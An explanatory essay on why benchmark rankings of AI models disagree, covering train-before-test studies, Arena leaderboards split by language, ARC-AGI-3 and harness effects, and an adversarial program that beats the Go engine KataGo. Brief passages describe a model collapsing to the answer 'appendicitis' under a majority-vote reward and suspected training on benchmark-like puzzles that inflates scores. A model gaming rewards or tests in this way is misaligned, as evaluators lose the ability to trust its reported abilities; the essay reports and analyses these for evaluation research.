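Two benchmarks can rank the same models differently because they measure different abilities, or because the models are unequally prepared for them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied unequal preparation, which they call "training on the test task". They distinguish it from cheating, where a model has seen the test questions. A developer who adds thousands of multiple-choice science questions to the training data, none of them from the test, has done nothing wrong, but the model will do better on a multiple-choice science test than an equally capable model without that practice.

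Two tests can rank the same language models differently solely because the models have practised for different tests. Suppose that without practice, model A would score 70 on either test and model B would score 65, and that practising for a test adds 10 points to a model's score on it. If A has practised only for test 2 and B only for test 1, B leads 75 to 70 on test 1 and A leads 80 to 65 on test 2. If both practise for both tests, A leads 80 to 75 on each.

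### Giving every model the same training

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine, and most are multiple-choice. For each benchmark, the researchers followed the same steps with every model:

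1. Fine-tune the model (continue its training on a small, specific set of examples) on practice questions that come with the benchmark, using up to 50,000 of them.
2. Repeat this at three learning rates, and keep the version that does best on a separate set of validation questions.
3. Score that version on the test questions, and rank the models by their scores.

This produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models. The researchers compared the resulting rankings with those from direct evaluation, which tests each model as released.

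They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 under direct evaluation and 0.76 after equal training. Ignoring ties, two typical benchmarks put about 440 of the 1,830 pairs among 61 models in opposite orders before the training and about 220 after it.

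After equal training, agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The τ between the two mathematics tests rose from 0.55 to 0.84. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions without answer options, had been an outlier, but its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. A single general factor accounted for 86% of the variance, up from 70%. Zhang and his co-authors infer that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from differences in what the models happened to be trained on.

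Their choice of benchmarks helps the method a little. They left out five on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with training, which leaves only tests where training improved most models. A more serious worry is that fine-tuning might create the agreement by favouring whichever models respond best to one training recipe.

To check this, they measured perplexity, or how well a model predicts ordinary text, on documents from 2025 that none of the models could have seen. Among base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards (τ of 0.78), so the order was largely there before fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51. The researchers put this down to instruction training, which tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting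 general text.

### What equal training leaves unexplained

The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Almost any test will rank the largest above the smallest, much as almost any test ranks a 2025 model above one from 2019. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared models of similar size. The figures are the average τ between benchmarks:

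| Parameters (billions) | Direct evaluation | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Equal training increases agreement between the benchmarks in every row, but agreement within each row remains lower than for all the models together. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still put about 36% of pairs in opposite orders. This matters to anyone choosing between models that fit on the same computer, because those models will mostly come from the same row.

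Results for families of models show the same dependence on scale. The seven Yi models took similar amounts of computing power to train, and their τ rose only from 0.25 to 0.30. The eight Pythia models differ in size by a factor of about 170, and their τ rose from 0.25 to 0.88.

All eight Pythia models learned from the same text, so differences in training data can't explain why the benchmarks ranked them so differently before fine-tuning. More likely, these small models were close to guessing on many of the tests, and their order was mostly due to chance. Fine-tuning would then have raised the larger ones above guessing. If so, the overall rise in agreement comes partly from making the tests more informative about weak models, and only partly from making preparation equal.

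Some models may only have needed examples of the format. When the researchers put five solved examples before each question, without fine-tuning, the average τ was 0.61, more than a third of the way from 0.52 to 0.76.

They suggest that the remaining disagreement comes from noise in the scores and from incomplete adaptation, since their fine-tuning adjusted only a small number of added parameters. The models may also differ in what they can learn to do well, and the experiment can't separate these possibilities. It also can't show that one underlying ability drives all the scores. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, so the results don't show whether training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

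### Practising on the test questions

Train-before-test needs practice questions, and many newer benchmarks have none. The choice of practice material also affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small math language model on four sets of 1,000 reasoning examples. Its accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of competition problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the training set.

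The alternative uses two stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. In the first stage, the model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. In the second, it practises on the test questions without their answers. It answers each question 32 times, and the training program rewards the most common answer as if it were correct.

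To check whether practising on test questions without the answers gives models an unfair advantage, Wang and Heckel let several models practise this way on half of MATH500 and scored them on both halves. Accuracy on the unseen half was almost the same as on the practised half.

They then compared rankings on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with free-form answers, and MathQA, which is multiple-choice. The rank correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it already agreed, and they continued to do so. This supports the earlier finding with a different kind of training, but on only three mathematics benchmarks.

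The method also changed how base models compared with versions fine-tuned for reasoning. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter mathematical model led the base model by an average of 27 points. After both were trained for the test, the gap nearly vanished. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's outputs and kept its lead. Preparation therefore explains many, but not all, of the reported gains.

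In a medical test, models had to choose between four possible conditions using a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scans. The accuracy of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, rose from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. Two models from the Qwen3 family ended up about as accurate as human doctors. The second stage can fail badly without the first, single-example stage. One model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases, because rewarding the most common answer makes it even more common. Wang and Heckel say that the method is poorly suited to tasks like programming, because agreement between answers is weak evidence that code is correct.

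### Current skill and potential

These experiments separate a model's current skill, which is what it can do as released, from its potential, which is what it could do after the same training as its rivals. One Llama base model in Wang and Heckel's tests solved 0.6% of MATH500 as released and 40.5% after that training. A fine-tuned version of the same model solved 50.0% before the training and 46.3% after it. The two are far apart in current skill but fairly close in potential. The scores before training come from other researchers' papers, so the test conditions also differed between the before and after scores.

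Someone who will use a model unmodified needs the ranking by current skill. If a clinic installs Gemma-3-1B as it comes, its doctors will get a model that scores 21.9%. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, a plain account of the first experiment, its lead author Zhang (2026) recommends direct leaderboards for this purpose. He recommends train-before-test for people who plan to fine-tune a model on their own data, and for developers deciding which version of an unfinished model to keep training. Neither ranking quite fits a user who puts a few solved examples in each prompt, which falls between using a model unmodified and fine-tuning it.

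People who use models unmodified need the less stable ranking. A high place on one benchmark is weaker evidence of performance on the next task when the model's preparation may not extend to it. These users should test models on the intended task, with the prompts and harness they will use in practice.

Potential also depends on the environment, including the practice material, the training method and the number of examples. A model that learns quickly from ten examples may fall behind another after 50,000, just as take-the-best lost its lead over regression when the samples grew. Train-before-test gives every model the same conditions, but someone still has to choose them.

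One argument for ranking models by potential is that developers would gain less from preparing for particular tests. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats the competition for leaderboard places as a game between developers and proves that the game has no Nash equilibrium under current benchmarks. This means that whatever strategies the developers choose, at least one of them could gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. If every model gets the same tuning before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the models rank by their underlying quality.

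The models in these experiments are old and small by current standards. Those in the study by Zhang and colleagues range from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the Qwen2.5 series, released in 2024. Testing the leading commercial models would be difficult because some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune them. We don't yet know whether equal training would bring rankings of the latest models together to the same extent.

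### From commonsense benchmarks to other tasks

A user choosing a model usually wants to know about tasks that no benchmark covers. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested how well four popular commonsense benchmarks predict performance on other tasks. It ran 23 open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters on the benchmarks and on eight other tasks that call for similar reasoning. These included working out what a character wrongly believes, recognising an indirect request, identifying types of sarcasm, and tracking physical changes in a story. The models got no extra training, so the results concern the skills they already had.

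On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places. In two random orders of 23 models, the average difference would be 7.7 places, so the benchmarks did only a little better than chance on this measure. They were also poor at identifying the best models. Gevers and Daelemans compared the top three models on a benchmark with the top three on a task by dividing the number of models in both lists by the number in at least one. Two lists score 0.2 if they share one model and 0.5 if they share two, and the average score never exceeded 0.25.

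The correlations behind these averages varied widely by task. WinoGrande, a benchmark about what ambiguous pronouns refer to, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task. The story task was also fairly predictable from the benchmarks. Some correlations were negative for tasks about what a speaker implies without saying it. Overall, benchmarks correlated less with tasks from the domain they were labeled as testing, such as social reasoning, than with tasks from other domains.

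In direct evaluation by Zhang and colleagues, the same four benchmarks agreed quite well with one another, with a τ of 0.65 to 0.84 for each pair. So even when several benchmarks give similar rankings, a new task that seems to need the same ability may rank the models differently.

Some of the reversals are probably noise, because the tasks had only 31 to about 200 questions each. A model that gets half of all such questions right would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points on a 31-question test, which is enough to reorder models of similar ability. The researchers also scored each model by which of the given answers it gave the highest probability. Users normally read written answers, and scoring those could produce a different ranking. Most of the models are from 2024 or earlier. The study is good evidence that a commonsense score can't replace a test of the task itself, but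 weaker evidence of how often the order of two particular models would reverse.

Gevers and Daelemans also tested revised versions of the benchmarks that leave out faulty questions or reword the originals. These did not reliably predict the tasks any better, and the reworded version of WinoGrande was a much worse predictor of the false-belief task, with a correlation of 0.35.

### One leaderboard for many groups of users

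Even on one platform with one scoring rule, the ranking can depend on who writes the prompts. On Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into a ranking. It gives each language model a positive strength, and the chance that users prefer model A to model B is a/(a + b), where a and b are their strengths. A language model with strength 3 should win 75% of its votes against one with strength 1.

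Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, fitted this method to about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages, then separately to the votes from each language, language family and type of task. The top five models in the global ranking moved by an average of 5 to 14 places across language families. xAI's Grok-4 was third overall but last among users of Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa. Dividing votes by language made much more difference than dividing them by task alone.

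Arena's global ranking is roughly an average across groups of voters, weighted by each group's number of votes. A small group can therefore disagree strongly with the ranking without affecting it much. Its members may want different things from an answer, or some models may be worse in their language because those models were trained on less of it. Either way, an Arabic speaker who relies on the global ranking could choose the wrong model.

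How far each model moves in the rankings is less certain. The researchers accepted any group with at least 50 votes, but 52 models form 1,326 pairs, so 50 votes leave nearly all pairs without a direct comparison. In Italian creative writing, for example, users preferred one of Meta's Llama models to a small version of GPT-4.1, and OpenAI's o3 to an Amazon model. The method ranked all four together, although nobody had compared either model in the first pair with either in the second.

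Moondra and colleagues also judged each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, which rewards overfitting. They report that five well-chosen rankings together account for over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold. But a random ordering puts the winner of a given vote above the loser half the time. If five random orderings all gave high-confidence predictions, at least one would be correct for about 1 − (1/2)⁵ = 97% of votes. Fitting the rankings on half of each group's votes and scoring them on the other half would be a fairer test. The models in this study date from July 2024 to July 2025, so their rankings are out of date.

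### When new weights barely change the order

Some rankings change little when the priorities do. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, scored seven models on 975 questions from four benchmarks, using six measures:

- correctness
- consistency of answers when the model repeats a question
- robustness to rewording
- logical coherence from one step of the reasoning to the next
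- efficiency, which weighs correctness against the length of the answer
- stability of the reasoning across repeated runs

When the measures were combined with different weights to represent different uses, the models kept much the same order under most weightings. Weightings that emphasised efficiency caused a few reversals, and the rankings differed most among the smaller open models.

The order was stable largely because correctness, consistency, robustness and efficiency rose and fell together. Part of this agreement comes from how Şenol and colleagues defined the measures. They calculated robustness only on questions that a model had first answered correctly, and their efficiency score also depends on correctness. Logical coherence did not correlate significantly with any other measure. Seven models also form only 21 pairs in which a reversal could appear. A buyer who weights these qualities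 differently could probably use the same ranking, but the questions and the language stayed the same throughout, and the largest reversals occurred in studies where those changed.

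## ARC-AGI-3: simple explorers, then frontier models, in unfamiliar games

If unequal practice distorts rankings, one remedy is to test agents on tasks none of them has practised. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, built ARC-AGI-3 with this aim. It is a collection of small video games with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win.

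The benchmark grew out of Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, rather than skill at any particular task. By this definition, a program that needed millions of practice games to master Go could be less intelligent than a person who plays worse but learned in a week. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Someone still has to choose which skills to test and how to measure efficiency. An efficient learner could save time, data, computing power or risk, but the foundation chose to count the actions it takes.

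### How the games work

Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. In the game ls20, for example, the player moves around a map and must change a symbol until it matches a target. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go", and relied only on basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and things that pursue goals.

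Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competitions. Each game has several levels, which start easy and then combine what the player has learned so far. An agent's score on a level is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took, and h is roughly the median number among people who completed the level on their first attempt. An agent that beats the human figure gets a little extra credit, up to a cap. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the game's score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. The score can't exceed the share of the levels that the agent completed.

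Suppose agent X completes only the first two of five levels, using as many actions as people do, and agent Y completes all five but uses five times as many actions as people on each. X scores 1/15 + 2/15 = 20%. Y scores (1/5)² = 4% on every level and overall. X therefore scores higher, although Y completes more levels. If the ratio were not squared, Y would also score 20% and tie with X.

Only actions in the game count towards the score, so a model can reason at length or run a program between moves without lowering it. The foundation argues that counting actions allows direct comparison between people and machines and penalises agents that try everything.

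The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two finished, so 100% isn't a typical person's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### The 2025 preview

The foundation first tried the format in the summer of 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists the main entries in a 30-day competition, with their results on the hidden games:

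| Agent | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small neural network | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of game states, with a small network | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of game states | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play with some rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
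| Fluxonian | Language model (GPT-4.1) writing code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play and a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model, crashed often | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

StochasticGoose, from the Tufa Labs team, learned during play which actions were likely to change the screen and tried those more often. In the public game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks that achieved nothing before it learned which parts of the screen were clickable and started to make progress.

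The competition ranked agents by levels completed, which put four simple explorers ahead of every agent that used a language model. Scoring the agents relative to people instead puts Fluxonian second and moves the third-placed explorer down to sixth. The rank correlation between the two orders is only about 0.3. The score relative to people rewards using fewer moves, so an agent that completes a few levels efficiently can outrank one that completes many levels inefficiently.

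### An agent that maps the game

Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe the third-placed agent. It uses no training and forms no idea of what a game is about. On each turn it does the following:

1. It divides the screen into connected patches of a single colour. In a game with clicks, this replaces 4,096 possible targets with one per patch.
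2. It finds the probable status bar, which often counts the remaining steps, and ignores it. Otherwise almost every screen would look new.
3. It sorts the patches into five priority groups according to how much they look like buttons, based on size, shape and colour.
4. It checks whether it has seen this screen before. If not, it adds the screen to a map, with an arrow showing which action led there.
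5. If the current screen has untried actions in the highest priority group, it picks one at random.
6. If there are none, it takes the shortest known route to a screen that has some.
7. When it has tried them all, it admits the next priority group and carries on.

The map stays accurate because the games are deterministic, meaning the same action on the same screen always has the same result. The agent never has to repeat an experiment, and it can always find its way back to a place it hasn't fully explored.

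Rudakov and colleagues compared this agent with a random one and with Fluxonian, an agent that was built on a leading developer's language model and could write code to test its ideas. Each agent had 4,000 actions per game. On the three hidden games, Fluxonian completed 5 levels, slightly fewer than the random agent's 6, and the full mapping agent completed 10.

Unlike take-the-best, which owed its advantage to small samples, the explorers did well because they could act cheaply. Fluxonian had to consult its language model before every step, and managed only about 4,000 steps per game in the eight hours allowed. In the same time, the mapping agent could take tens of thousands, and it completed a median of 16 hidden levels. (It completed only 12 in the competition, because a bug sometimes made it reset the game over and over.)

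That explains the large gap in the competition, but not why random play kept up when everyone had the same number of actions. The evidence for that result is weak. The simple agents' figures are medians of five runs, while Fluxonian's comes from a single run, and the difference is one level. There were only three hidden games, and 7 of the mapping agent's 10 levels came from one of them. The organisers also concluded that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search", so an agent could complete them without understanding them.

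The mapping agent's map becomes unmanageable in games with very many possible screens, and Rudakov and colleagues expect the agent to fail if the rules involve chance or the screen doesn't show the whole game.

### The redesigned games

For the full release in March 2026, the foundation tried to prevent this kind of success. Its testers ran random play for up to a million steps on each game and required that it solve no level after the introductory one. They also mapped the games' own states, much as the mapping agent had done, to estimate how often random play would win, and rejected levels that it would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

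The scoring also became harsher. On the official leaderboard, testers stop an agent once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. The sixth level of vc33 takes about 50 actions, so the limit would be about 250. StochasticGoose had used more than that before it found out what it could click on. Because the redesign changed both the games and the scoring in ways that hurt explorers, the preview's ranking is weak evidence of how the same agents would have placed on the new version.

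At first, language models did no better. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%. All four were near the top of broad indices at the time. Their order here means very little, because across 55 games the 0.4-point gap between first and last equals 22% of the score for a single game. An agent could close that gap by completing the first two levels of one five-level game at roughly human pace.

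The foundation argued from these results that the models' reasoning, unlike human reasoning, was tied to their knowledge of a domain, and that they had only a limited ability to deal with new domains. If so, their high scores on mathematics and coding tests would not carry over to unfamiliar games until somebody trained them on similar ones.

### From under 1% to 81% in eight months

The scores soon rose. The table shows notable results with the foundation's standard harness, which presents the games to every model the same way.

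| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

(The May figure is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the one for Opus 5 from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).)

OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzling because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. After examining the model's attempts, the company's researchers attributed much of the trouble to the harness, which caused the model to lose earlier information in two ways.

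First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It kept the model's past moves and the brief notes written alongside them, but without the reasoning, the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Second, the harness kept only the latest 175,000 characters of the record. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 screens. In a level that takes 50 actions, the model's first experiments would drop out of the record before it finished.

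OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which means summarising a conversation when it gets too long and continuing from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

Sol's 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2% come from different games and settings, though The Decoder reported the result as OpenAI beating Opus 5. The public games are easier, and with the standard harness Sol scored 1.7 times as high on them as on the semi-private ones. If that ratio held with the new settings, Sol's 38.3% would correspond to about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5's score.

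A more elaborate harness had an even larger effect. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, and two Claude models together scored 99%. These scores are slightly inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran each game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Even so, Sol's score on the same 25 games ranged from 13% to 95%, mostly because of differences in the harness.

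### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model with two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
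| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes down. The foundation uses it to compare models through the same minimal interface, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, so it measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Memory is a fixed part of the environment under the standard harness, whereas the Provider Adapter counts it as part of the agent.

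Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness at maximum effort. It was also cheaper to run, since it didn't have to keep rediscovering the rules.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, soon compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The comparison is misleading because Astra's score used the adapter and Sol's used the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

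Chollet accepts general-purpose settings if their developers did not create them for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can use them. He told The Decoder that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but that this is acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The adapter is also arguably justified in comparisons with people, because human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, although they had no notepad or programming tools.

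With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as people do or better. They had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI models learned to finish the games. Astra's notes help explain this result. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained.

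Counting money instead of actions reverses the ranking. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game finished. Both comparisons measure how efficiently a skill is acquired, and Chollet's definition doesn't say which resource should count.

### The order of the leading models

By November, several models were close to the maximum. The first column below shows scores with the standard harness, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. The second shows scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, which for Astra and Argon come from the Provider Adapter. Fable's score in the second column is well above its score with the standard harness, so it presumably comes from the Provider Adapter too.

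| Model | Standard harness | Listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads Astra by 11 points in the first column and trails it in the second, although the models and the type of game are the same. With the standard harness, a model scores higher if it writes down the right things. With the adapter, this matters much less, and the scores are too close to the maximum to separate the models well.

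Broad indices don't show which order is right. In September, the previous version of Fable scored higher than the previous version of Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, but the two were level after the tests changed. Also in September, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Astra appeared to score higher than Fable on most of the benchmarks OpenAI reported, and that Fable 5 had no published ARC-AGI-3 score at the time.

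Across a wider range of models, ARC-AGI-3 agrees well with an older test. Nine models released in October and November have listed scores on both ARC-AGI-3 and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The rank correlation is 0.88, but the gaps between models are completely different:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
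| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Inkling 2 Small finished behind Argon on both tests, by 10 points on the puzzles and 95 on the games. Its position behind Argon on the games could have been predicted from the puzzle scores, but hardly the size of the gap. Some of the difference may again come from memory settings, if the smaller models ran with the standard harness.

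The December competition shows how well a weaker model can do with good software around it. Entrants had to run their agents offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won with 72.56%, and that nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize, which required 100%. The team had already moved away from its simple explorer by June, when it won ARC Prize's milestone award with a small open language model that wrote and ran code.

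Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using an openly available language model on a single graphics card. The agent tests its ideas with short bursts of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files, so it can still use them after its working memory fills up. It has no learned strategy for exploring, and its weights don't change in response to the test games. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any single component.

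### Whether the early reversal was a lasting mismatch

A later result on the same games suggests that language models are not simply the wrong kind of agent for unfamiliar games, as it was reasonable to suspect in 2025. Before the full release, researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a language model search its own history with code. It completed all three public preview games in about as many actions as people take. The mapping agent had completed a median of 14 levels on those games, a little over half, in a full eight-hour run. This reversed the earlier order, but both teams could study the games in advance, so neither result shows how well the agents cope with something new.

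Memory accounts for part of the change, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results with three different harnesses show, but it can't account for all of it. When the foundation tried the Duke harness on games the harness's designers had not seen, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. Training must also have mattered, since Astra scored eight times as high as Sol with the standard harness.

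Outsiders don't know what that training contained. Developers could have taught their models to reason better in general, or had them practise on many similar games. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' correct colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

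There is a little evidence of this kind for ARC-AGI-3. The researcher Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having trained on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what data was used. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning, since the conventional puzzle may not have tested novelty.

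This matters for Chollet's definition because the score counts only the actions an agent takes after it starts a game. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would look like a very efficient learner, even though it had done most of its learning beforehand. People also bring a lifetime of experience to the games, and nobody has found a way to adjust the score for either kind of preparation.

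The mismatch of 2025 was therefore not permanent for games like these. Leading models with adequate memory now play them better than the typical person, while many smaller models still score below 10%. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. An agent that has worked out such a game can rely on what it knows, because it faces no human or artificial opponent who can search for situations it handles badly.

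## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A Go player's environment includes the opponent, so two players can swap places in a ranking when their opponents change, even if the board, rules and scoring stay the same.

### Elo ratings

Chess and Go organisations commonly rank players with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has one number, R, and player A's expected score against player B is

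1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A player who wins 60 games out of 100 against another should be rated about 70 points higher, and one who wins four out of five about 240 points higher. This is the Bradley-Terry method that ranks language models on Arena, with each player's strength written as 10^(R/400).

The formula assumes that strength is a single number, so it can predict games between players who have never met. If A is 70 points above B, and B is 240 above C, then A is 310 above C and should win 86% of their games. The formula can't account for C having a style that troubles A.

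### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search explores how the game might continue. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated that with 512 visits the strongest KataGo network of the time had a rating of about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human. They got the 4,500 figure by chaining results between different programs and people, so it relies on Elo's assumption.

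They then trained an adversary, a program whose only goal was to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not see the network's internal numbers. When KataGo played without search, the first adversary beat it in 99.9% of games by getting it to end the game too early. After the researchers added a rule to KataGo to prevent this, the same adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it won in a different way.

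The second adversary won 95.7% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

KataGo misjudges whether large, ring-shaped groups of its own stones are safe, though a human would usually see the danger. It typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before it loses such a group.

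The adversary plays ordinary Go at a beginner's level. Wang and colleagues let the public play against it on a Go server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice grade. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. The adversary was at some disadvantage against people because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo's, but the researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped it much.

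### Three players and no consistent ratings

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Only the first win rate in the table is measured, and the other two are invented for illustration.

| Winner | Loser | Win rate | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | KataGo | 97.3% | 623 |
| KataGo | Amateur | 99% | 798 |
| Amateur | Adversary | 75% | 191 |

If the amateur's rating is 0, the last row gives the adversary a rating of −191. The second row gives KataGo 798, and the first gives the adversary 623 points more than KataGo, or 1,421. The adversary can't have both ratings. Changing the invented figures would not remove the contradiction, because the three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to zero, and they are all positive as long as each winner wins more than half the time.

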